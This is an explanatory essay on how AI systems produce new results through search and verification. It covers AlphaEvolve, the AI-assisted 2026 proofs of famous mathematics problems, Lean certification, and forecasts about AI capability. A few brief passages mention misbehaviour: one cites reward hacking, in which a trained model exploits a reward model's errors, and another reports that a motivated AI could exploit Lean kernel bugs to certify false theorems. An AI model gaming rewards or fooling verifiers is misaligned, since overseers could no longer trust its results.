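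Pass@k cannot show what the model learned in these cases. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that it does not identify which strategies a model uses or what in its pretraining made them reachable. A base model that fails 256 times might still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of success per attempt, or no realistic chance. Controlled tasks can better distinguish these possibilities, and so far they have given much stronger evidence for new combinations of taught skills than for new basic strategies.

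### Evolving programs

The same cycle of attempts and checks can produce new results without changing a model's weights. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. The user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that scores any proposed solution. The system picks some of the better programs found so far, and Gemini models rewrite parts of them. The evaluator scores the new versions, and the good ones can be rewritten in the next round. Bad changes do little harm because the evaluator filters them out. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations.

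AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the four-by-four case with 49. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announcement reports a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. AlphaEvolve found it by improving a program that searches for such methods, over 15 mutations. If one mutation in 100 had been useful, a single blind attempt would have had a $10^{-30}$ chance of finding all 15, while keeping each improvement as it came would have taken about 1,500 tries.

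Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. One improvement was an arrangement in 11 dimensions of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere of the same size. A computer can check such an arrangement by calculating distances, even though finding one may be hard.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) follow-up listed practical uses, including 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants and 10.4% more efficient delivery routes. These are the company's own figures, and companies choose which successes to report. The list still helps show where the method works, because almost every entry has a number that a computer can calculate and try to improve.

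### Tasks without a verifier

Much valuable work has no such number. For example, no program can determine whether an essay is insightful or whether a new field of research is worth starting. Developers often use a reward model instead, which is a network trained on human judgments to score answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that the model being trained can find and exploit the reward model's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. This happens because, when good answers are rare, wrongly accepting even a small share of the bad ones can leave far more bad answers than good among those accepted.

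Training with a verifier might still help on tasks that have no verifier, if it taught general habits of good reasoning. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found limited transfer of this kind. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and with a verifier it levelled off whatever prompts the researchers used. Surprisingly, training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Rewards for good conversation can hardly teach much mathematics, so this training probably drew out ability that the base model already had, which fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion. The study covered only single answers of limited length without extended reasoning, so it provides little evidence about long research projects.

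Learning by trial and search also depends on how quickly guesses can be checked. A laboratory experiment is often an excellent check on a scientific idea, but at one experiment a week, testing 1,000 guesses would take about 19 years. Simulations are much faster, but they are reliable only if they include whatever determines the result in the real world.

### Associations, verifier and loop

The capability that emerges from search can't be credited to any single part, but we can examine the effect of changing each one. Better associations make the guesses more likely to be right. If the chance of guessing a step correctly rises from 1% to 10% in a ten-step problem, a search that checks every step needs 100 guesses instead of 1,000, while one that checks only the end needs $10^{10}$ instead of $10^{20}$. Scaling up a model's training can therefore make a huge difference when checks are scarce.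 Learned associations also replaced a great deal of computation in chess, where AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The verifier provides information that the learned associations may lack about which unlikely guesses are right. The loop preserves each success so that the next attempt can build on it. Replacing the model while keeping the verifier and loop gives some idea of how much those two parts matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system in the style of AlphaEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks and showed that openly available models can do well in such a loop. The results therefore do not depend entirely on one company's best model, but they may still depend on a good language model of some kind, since random changes to a program usually break it.

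People also contribute, mostly by designing the evaluator. Google DeepMind says it set up most of the mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions. An evaluator that rewards the right intermediate progress can contain much of the insight needed to solve a problem.

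Capability gained through search carries over to the model only if the model is trained on the results. AlphaZero's network was trained on the results of its searches and learned part of what they found, so the network itself became a better player. AlphaEvolve stores the better programs it finds, but the language model that proposed them does not become more capable unless developers train it on those programs.

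A loop that keeps improving is open-ended only if it keeps getting worthwhile problems. Hassabis thinks true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas AlphaGo only found new strategies within Go. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) took an early step toward automating the choice of problems. One model writes short programs whose outputs become training data for a second model, and reinforcement learning rewards the first for data at the edge of what the second can predict. Neither model trains on human data, yet the second model's loss on natural data falls predictably as computation increases. Cowsik and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and a falling loss is still far from useful ability. The reward also favours data that the second model can learn but hasn't yet, which is much easier to measure than whether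 a problem is worth solving.

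## Open problems solved by AI in 2026

A computer can check a complete proof in any area of mathematics, so the field is unusually well suited to trial and error. In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These results are impressive, but it is harder to judge whether the systems did more than recombine what was in their training data. The companies chose the problems themselves and disclosed little about their prompts or computing budgets.

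### Two counterexamples

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about $2n$ pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, such a point has 12 neighbours one unit away, which makes about $6n$ pairs. These neighbours are five steps along one axis, or three steps along one axis and four along the other, since $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. Still finer grids allow more such combinations, so the number of pairs can grow slightly faster than $n$. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

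OpenAI announced on 20 May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The sceptic Gary Marcus called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* (2026). According to the newsletter Understanding AI, it was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. Mathematicians had believed for nearly 80 years that grids were about the best possible, so the model could not have found the disproof by repeating the prevailing opinion in its training data. It might still have combined known constructions in a way nobody had tried.

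The second counterexample concerns polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, calculating each new number with a polynomial. One example is $F(x,y) = (x+y^2,\; y)$. Another polynomial map undoes it by subtracting the square of the second output from the first. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks tiny regions around each point. For this example it is

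$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2y\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1.$$

The Jacobian conjecture, then 87 years old, held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. A counterexample must have a constant nonzero determinant but send two different inputs to the same output, so no map can undo it.

On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem and that several independent mathematicians verified the answer. Checking the counterexample requires only calculating the determinant and substituting the two inputs, which is far easier than finding the polynomials. But the polynomials do not show how Claude found them,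 and either a new idea or a clever search through many candidates could have led to them.

### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density that cannot be compressed, with suitable units, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0,$$

where $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows what breaking down means. If $dy/dt = y^2$ and $y$ starts at 1, then $y = 1/(1-t)$, which becomes infinite at $t = 1$. The Navier–Stokes question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The official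 problem accepts an example of breakdown under a smooth outside force, and OpenAI announced in September that its agents had found one.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem for a year. According to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, OpenAI staff read a cryptic post by Alpöge on 31 August as a sign that Anthropic had solved a Millennium problem. The next day OpenAI put a powerful model and millions of dollars' worth of computing to work on several mathematical problems. It announced its Navier–Stokes result about a week later, and Alpöge and Buckmaster posted papers on breakdown in related fluid equations the same day.

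Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

The history of the problem affects how much of the result one can credit to the AI. Buckmaster credits the basic idea of forcing a breakdown to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had pursued it for several years. If OpenAI's system followed their programme, it completed a plan that they had not yet been able to finish. Even a rumour that someone is close to a solution helps, because it suggests that a large search will succeed. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, also with help from AI.

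### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). The manuscripts came from attempts at about 4,000 problems. The success rate would be 18% if each manuscript fully solved a different problem, but manuscripts can overlap or contain only partial results. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results.

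Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *After the heroes* (2026), Neal McBurnett writes that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he did not understand them. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that several AI results without Lean proofs had needed retraction by 20 November, but none with Lean proofs had.

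### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any given number. It predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how large this error can become as the count extends to larger numbers.

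The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for suitable complex numbers $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to other values of $s$. Apart from some well-understood cases, Riemann proposed that the function equals zero only where the real part of $s$ is ½, so that all the other zeros lie on one vertical line. A zero with real part $\beta$ contributes an error of roughly $x^\beta$ to the estimate of the primes up to $x$. If every $\beta$ is ½, the error is at most about $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x/8\pi$ for all but small $x$. For a trillion that is 1.1 million, a limit that the actual error easily meets.

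Two earlier AI results had come closer to the hypothesis without proving it. In August, according to Anthropic, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, told Scientific American that this work offered no pathway to the full hypothesis. Even a share of 100% would allow exceptions, because there are infinitely many zeros. Aaronson also cites an AI proof that no zero is more than 3/8 from the line, which limits the error to roughly $x^{7/8}$. At one trillion, this limit is about 32 billion, which is poor, but it becomes useful for much larger numbers.

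On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. The note's timeline, which Claude compiled, runs from a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to the generalized Riemann hypothesis on 16 November. The generalized version covers a wider family of functions. The newsletter thezvi attributes the first entry to an announcement by OpenAI, so the six weeks of work may have started from a rival company's AI result.

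### How the proof works

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove an analogue of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method limits how many solutions an equation can have. Roughly, one builds a nonzero polynomial of degree $D$ that equals zero at every solution $m$ times over, as $(x-2)^3$ does three times over at 2. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros counted this way, so the number of solutions $N$ satisfies

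$$N \le D/m.$$

With $D = 1{,}000$ and $m = 20$, there can be at most 50 solutions. The limit is strong because of the repetition count $m$, called the multiplicity. Mathematicians establish the multiplicity by taking derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so mathematicians could not simply apply the same method to the primes.

Alpöge writes that he combined two ideas in a toy version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. A chain of theta lifts replaced multiplicity. A theta lift turns one kind of automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another. Each lift in the chain fills part of the role that multiplicity has in Stepanov's method.

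The proof applies this to a sum over prime powers. Every power of a prime $p$ contributes $\ln p$, and other numbers contribute nothing. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 contribute $\ln 2$ each, 3 and 9 contribute $\ln 3$ each, and 5 and 7 contribute $\ln 5$ and $\ln 7$, for a total of $\ln 2520 \approx 7.8$. Under the hypothesis, the sum up to $X$ stays close to $X$, with an error of about $\sqrt{X}$ apart from logarithmic factors. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, or about a million for a sum up to a trillion.

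The number $\sqrt{X}$ is a natural guess, since it matches the error that the hypothesis allows, and Alpöge himself asks what else the length could have been. The surprising part is that anyone could control such a long chain. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean code, confirms that the proof uses chains of about this length. It divides the argument into three stages:

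1. Theta lifts and other tools from number theory show that certain combinations of prime sums stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$, for any small $\varepsilon$, throughout some stretches from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$. There are such stretches at arbitrarily large $Y$.
2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push those sums above the limit in one of the stretches, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to its left either.

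Most of the difficulty is in the number theory of the first stage. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has explained the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the argument's main ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. For example, a nonzero whole number divisible by $2^{10}$ must be at least 1,024, so if a multiple of $2^{10}$ can be shown to be smaller than that, it must be zero. This resembles Stepanov's use of a polynomial that cannot have more zeros than its degree allows.

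It is less certain how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The Lean code can establish that the theorem is true, but not who had which idea, and Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or his computing budget. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warns that it "might make zero sense". Alpöge is also an Anthropic employee, and his account appeared the day after the company's shares began trading.

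### What the Lean check certifies

A small program called a kernel checks that every step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms and from results already proved. The final theorem could still mean something other than what people think it means, or the kernel could have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities addressed both risks in their certification of 21 November. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and experts had already carefully reviewed its statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem was exactly this statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several kernels written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these kernels have been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. The checks ran on a plain export of the proof, so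 malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a motivated AI could exploit such a bug. He sees no sign that this happened here, and the AI would have had to fool several independent checkers at once. A claimed refutation spread widely online, but experts continued to accept the proof (Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*). The evidence that the theorem is true is therefore very strong.

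The communities' certificate covers the original Riemann hypothesis. For the generalized version, the illustrated guide reports that two independent kernels accepted the complete proof. Neither check explains why the hypothesis is true. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said on 24 November, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". To award its prize, the Clay Institute also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

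### Toward a readable proof

Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version had run to more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke. On 25 November Luke Sernau and other Anthropic staff used Claude to produce two much shorter Lean versions, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports. One favours readability and has about 300,000 lines, while the other has 76,000, less than half a percent of the original's length. The original's length was therefore a poor measure of how complicated the mathematics is.

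Several people have tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematical writing, mostly with help from AI. A late-November version of Rubinstein's account ran to 265 pages but left several intermediate results unproved. Root.cz lists two fuller accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but by about 1 December no one had completed an independent review of either. On 2 December Olga Holtz posted *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), which gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from the central arithmetic bound but does not prove the bound. Specialists could follow that derivation, but they still had no reviewed explanation of why the bound holds.

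### Guidance, new mathematics and understanding

Marcus offered the most sceptical interpretation two days after the release, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result amazing but argued that current AI could not have produced it alone. He gives three reasons to doubt that it shows general ability:

- Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work extensively.
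- Lean and Mathlib were essential, and fields such as medicine have nothing comparable.
- As far as Marcus had heard, the proof had not introduced any new techniques or concepts.

He compares it to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 through brute force but led to little outside chess.

The point about guidance is well supported, since Alpöge says he steered the project, but Claude could still have supplied ideas that he lacked. The point about verification applies to other fields, but it does not bear on whether the proof contains new mathematics. Marcus had very little evidence on that question, because almost nobody could have read the argument by 22 November. He also cited the figure of 250,000 pages as a sign that the proof was inelegant. Alpöge said the next day that the figure was a joke.

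Others expect the proof to contain important new mathematics. Maynard said that it could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results" once people understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof does connect the primes to long chains of theta lifts in a new way, but the two subjects were already related, since Riemann used a theta function to study the zeta function in 1859.

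In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (2026), Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede question whether the result counts as a proof in the full sense. They argue that proofs have traditionally given mathematicians ideas they can understand, share and build on. They note that ordinary proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that mathematicians trust them because people can examine the ideas for themselves. A formal proof can establish a theorem without giving anyone this understanding. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao made a similar complaint, comparing the work to strip-mining that takes all the fruit and leaves the landscape barren.

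This is a serious objection to treating the Lean code as finished mathematics. It matters less for judging the abilities of the system that produced the code, because an argument can be new even if it is unreadable. The objection may also weaken with time, since shorter versions appeared within a week. Any clear idea that mathematicians eventually extract from the code was presumably there from the start.

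### Telling recombination from invention

Every proof in Lean reduces to axioms and rules of logic that were known beforehand, so a test for invention that ruled out proofs made from known parts would rule out all of them. One could instead ask whether a proof's named techniques are new. Theta lifts and the other main tools listed in the illustrated guide existed long before this proof. Even applying one theta lift after another was not new, and mathematicians call the results iterated theta lifts. By this standard the proof looks like a recombination.

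However, famous human proofs also relied on existing methods. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem with tools that included Galois representations and Iwasawa theory, both of which also appear in the Riemann proof. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture built on Ricci flow, which Richard Hamilton had introduced two decades earlier. Stepanov adapted his polynomials with repeated zeros from older work on approximating irrational numbers by fractions. If these count as inventions, a proof can be inventive even when its ingredients are familiar.

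Perelman added a quantity, which he called entropy, that never decreases as the flow proceeds, and other mathematicians went on to use it. This suggests looking for new concepts that are very useful both in the proof and elsewhere. Lean makes part of this search measurable. If a proof uses a 50-line definition 1,000 times, writing it out each time would take 50,000 lines, so the definition makes the proof far shorter. Researchers could look for such definitions in the 76,000-line version and ask specialists whether any are new. A definition's absence from Mathlib would not show that it is new, because Mathlib still lacks much known mathematics.

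The other half of the test is whether the new concepts help solve different problems. The company Axiom Math said on 29 November that it had extended the method to a broader class of zeta functions. Its proof assumes three outside results as axioms, and nobody had yet confirmed that these match the published theorems they are based on. If the extension holds, it will be evidence that the original proof contains a reusable method, though the people and AI systems that extended it would deserve some of the credit.

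*How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains a record of work from Anthropic's August project. One copy of Claude instructed another to pursue an idea about zeros of the zeta function. The second copy worked for three and a half hours without making any network calls, found that the idea did not work, and then used the same mathematical object to obtain a result by a route that the instructions had not suggested. This record is better evidence of initiative than a finished theorem, because readers can compare the result with the instructions. But it omits the model's private reasoning, Anthropic chose which transcript to annotate, and the route might still have come from something in the training data.

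The inputs matter just as much outside mathematics. In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, much of the apparent discovery may have come from the group's prompts. A laboratory test could confirm how the enzymes work but couldn't show how much Claude contributed, just as Lean can't show who thought of the chain of theta lifts.

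A cleaner experiment would train a model only on mathematics from before a known discovery and test whether it could make that discovery. For Stepanov's argument, the data would have to stop before 1969. Success would show that the model could reach the idea without having been trained on it. The experiment would be hard to run well, because much less text exists from before 1969, and researchers who know the answer could easily hint at it in their prompts.

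A researcher whom Olle Häggström met proposed a different standard for creativity, which AI will meet when it comes up with a question as important as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström replies in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026) that current systems fail this test almost by definition, because mathematicians take years to decide that a question is important and AI systems have been doing independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. A fairer test would ask mathematicians to judge new questions without knowing whether a person or an AI posed them. Proposing a good question and finding a hard proof are also different abilities, so lacking the first wouldn't make the second mere imitation.

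The distinction between recombination and invention may therefore depend on how unlikely the combination was and how much other mathematics it makes possible. On the evidence available in early December, the Riemann proof is at least a combination that experts had missed despite 167 years of effort. A draft proof of more than 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and had shared it privately months earlier, may qualify that claim. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If it turns out to be right, a person will have found another route at about the same time.

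### Failures that nobody counts

Most failures go unreported, but Anthropic's August project is a partial exception. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, while 60 further copies vetted them and staff did little more than encourage it to keep going. Anthropic's published list of abandoned approaches includes one based on a theta tower, a series of theta lifts of a single form to ever larger groups of symmetries. The verdict was "no escape". Three months later, the successful proof centred on a chain of theta lifts. The two approaches need not have much else in common, but the list shows that a failed attempt is a poor guide to whether an ingredient will eventually be useful.

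One success is enough to show that a system and its users can produce a correct proof of this length, even if failures went unreported, because such a proof can't be a lucky guess. Selection is also less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis than for the other results. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, points out that people had named this problem in advance as a test, whereas sceptics could suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for it.

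Estimating how often such attempts succeed requires knowing about all of them. OpenAI's September campaign covered a number of problems but became known for solving one. The October release gave an approximate total of 4,000 problems, but its computing budget and the average difficulty of the problems are unclear. A company can also choose a large set of problems that suits its system, and mathematics has many open questions that nobody has seriously tried to answer.

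Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of 68 Erdős problems with a fixed budget. Astra solved two, or about 3%. With so few successes, the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 0.4% to 10%. Astra might have solved more with the kind of budget that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes. Still, 3% is a better guide than the year's headlines to how often a leading model solves an open problem with limited computing.

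## Impressive or merely functional: deployment figures and forecasts

GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of a fixed set of open problems in the same year that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. After the fact, people can fit very different accounts of what AI systems can do to both results, so predictions made in advance are a stricter test.

### What three views predict

On the template view, a system can solve problems it has memorized and close variants of them. More training adds more of these, so the system keeps getting more useful for common work. But it should go wrong on long tasks, which drift from anything it has memorized, and it should almost never solve a problem that experts have failed to solve.

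On the recombination view, a system can chain known methods in many new ways, and a verifier picks out the chains that work. If this view is right, such systems should solve famous problems in mathematics and programming, where checks are fast and accurate. In other fields, progress should be merely functional until someone builds a good check.

On the open-ended view, a system builds on its own results and carries what it learns into new fields. If that is right, AI performance in fields without verifiers should catch up with performance in fields that have them, people should start using concepts that AI introduced, and AI research should accelerate as AI does more of it.

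| | Template view | Recombination view | Open-ended view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common paid work | Steady gains | Steady gains | Fast gains |
| Old open problems in mathematics | Almost none solved | Many solved with known tools | Many solved, some with new concepts |
| Work that no program can check | Drafts for people to fix | Better drafts | Catches up with mathematics |
| AI research done by AI | Little speed-up | Speeds up the checkable parts | Speeds itself up |

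The top row barely distinguishes the views, so rising sales or wider use is weak evidence about which one is right. Both still matter a great deal to anyone who pays for the systems.

### A bearish forecast from March 2025

Thane Ruthenis's March 2025 essay *A Bear Case* made the template view unusually testable. He expects someone to find a different and much more dangerous approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, but he thought language models would stall well before then.

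In his model, adapted from the researcher Cole Wyeth, a language model is competent only at problems whose solutions appear in its training data and at problems very similar to those. His main evidence was that language models did well at one task and badly at another so similar that any person who could do the first could do the second. He argued that people overestimate how far models generalize because they have a poor idea of what the training data contain.

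Ruthenis also argued that users unwittingly do much of the thinking. If a model offers eight ideas at each step of a project and only one is any good, choosing the right one takes three bits of information, which hardly feels like work to an expert. Over ten steps the expert supplies 30 bits. A model choosing at random would get all ten steps right about once in a billion attempts ($8^{10}$). He claimed that models left to themselves picked the good ideas no more often than chance.

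From this he drew predictions, some with dates. The table sets the main ones against events up to early December 2026.

| Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, probably falls by the end of 2025 | Its hardest tier held out until September 2026 | Too early |
| Longer chains of thought probably don't lead to "math being solved" | AI settled several famous problems, but still fails on most open ones | Right in the letter, wrong about the scale of progress |
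| Agents break down in complex software projects | Coding agents became widely usable around December 2025 | Wrong |
| Reports of AI innovating on its own turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | True of some reports, but not of the best mathematical results | Wrong as a general rule |
| Productivity gains come mostly from AI as a tool | Large gains in activity, much smaller ones in output | Right so far |
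| No broadly capable agents from this approach by the 2030s | Not yet due | Open |

The FrontierMath entry needs a caveat because Epoch AI added the hardest tier in July 2025, after he wrote. The best score on that tier was about 5% at the time. By September 2026, Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

His clearest mistake concerns agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In March 2025 he thought they were about as bad at staying on target as in the days of GPT-3.5, and he expected the case for rival models to disappear by the end of that year. But agents improved at about that time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and AI researcher, was still calling agents slop in October 2025. By February Karpathy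 had changed his mind, writing in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

The prediction about innovation also failed, though Ruthenis had found real faults in the examples of his day. In one, researchers had given the AI a problem they already knew had an accessible answer, which he reckoned was 90% of the work. That complaint doesn't fit the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. OpenAI says that it tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and that the model solved this one autonomously, and nobody had known that it had an accessible answer. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. The model used known tools, apparently for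 the first time on this problem. This is what the recombination view predicts, and it goes beyond what the template view allows.

### The exception for mathematics

Ruthenis made one exception to his forecast. He wrote that if mathematics were solved, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might be void. Whether the events of 2026 met that condition depends on what "solved" means.

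A later essay, *4 Scenarios and 2 Modifiers*, counts mathematics as automated if a model, given a precisely stated problem and a huge but affordable amount of computing, can do in hours what would take a mathematician a decade. The essay appears to be Ruthenis's own restatement and dates from 2025, before the big results. The Riemann proof took about six weeks with an exceptional mathematician steering it, and a 3% success rate on open problems is far from solving any problem posed. So the exception does not strictly apply yet, though mathematics has moved much closer to it than he expected.

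The restatement also makes the exception much less damaging, because it argues that models could automate formal mathematics without becoming generally intelligent. People can hold only a few ideas in mind at once and learn only so much in a lifetime, so they often have to invent a concept to get through a hard proof. A model with a long context and a vast store of theorems may not need one. The essay gives a probability of about 80% that language models will neither become generally intelligent nor lead to anything like runaway AI improvement, and 5% that they are already generally intelligent.

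This is a serious argument, and he made it before he needed it to defend his view. It also means that his model rules out less. In March 2025, a large success in mathematics would have counted against his view. After the restatement, only the invention of new ideas would, and he says he cannot define that precisely.

### Had language models had an insight by 2025?

Wyeth had put the sceptical case even more bluntly in early 2025, when he wrote that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any area of science, despite having memorized more than any person could. Abram Demski, another researcher, asked publicly whether anyone knew of a counterexample.

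Demski himself offered an example, cautioning that it was a rumour. A chemist was reportedly stuck on a step in a synthesis and could find no help online. A language model gave a plausible explanation of the problem and suggested a change, which worked. Even knowing the answer, the chemist could not find it online. Demski thought such insights plausible because models can piece together facts that are only implicit in their training data. In an experiment he cited, researchers trained a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, and it could then identify the city as Paris.

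The other examples all ran into objections:

- Google's AI "co-scientist" produced five hypotheses about a biological question, one of which matched the researchers' own unpublished finding. It then emerged that they had published a related result and had given it to the system.
- FunSearch, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve, found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, a new record. But it had generated millions of programs to do so, with the language model as one component of a larger search.
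- Three mathematicians credited language models with proposing a conjecture and with finding a more elegant proof than their own. They had already proved it themselves, however, and had to pick the good proof out of many bad ones.

Wyeth said that the last example moved him slightly. He also said that a proof of any open conjecture in mathematics would count, as long as nobody had made up the conjecture for the purpose. The results of 2026 include several such proofs, so the question is closed by that standard.

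One participant in the exchange argued that much human insight also consists of thinking up five half-baked ideas and discarding four, and the point has held up. If a model supplies the ideas and a person discards the bad ones, it seems odd to give the person all the credit. People who do so until the model can manage the whole process alone will mistake a gradual handover for a sudden leap. The argument counts against Ruthenis's 30 bits, because his example depends on having a good idea among the eight as well as on the expert's choices.

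Wyeth has since changed his mind. Within a year of setting out his model, he wrote that it did not seem to be holding up, because he had underestimated how far AI models that write out their reasoning could scale. He had also suspected that much recent progress was illusory, and that careful measurements of task length would reveal this before the measured lengths reached eight hours. They passed eight hours in 2026. Wyeth conceded a bet on the subject to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and now thinks it more likely than not that very capable AI will arrive very soon.

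### How long a task models can finish

The measurements come from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate, though the model itself may take only minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A correction in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 range from about three months to just over four.

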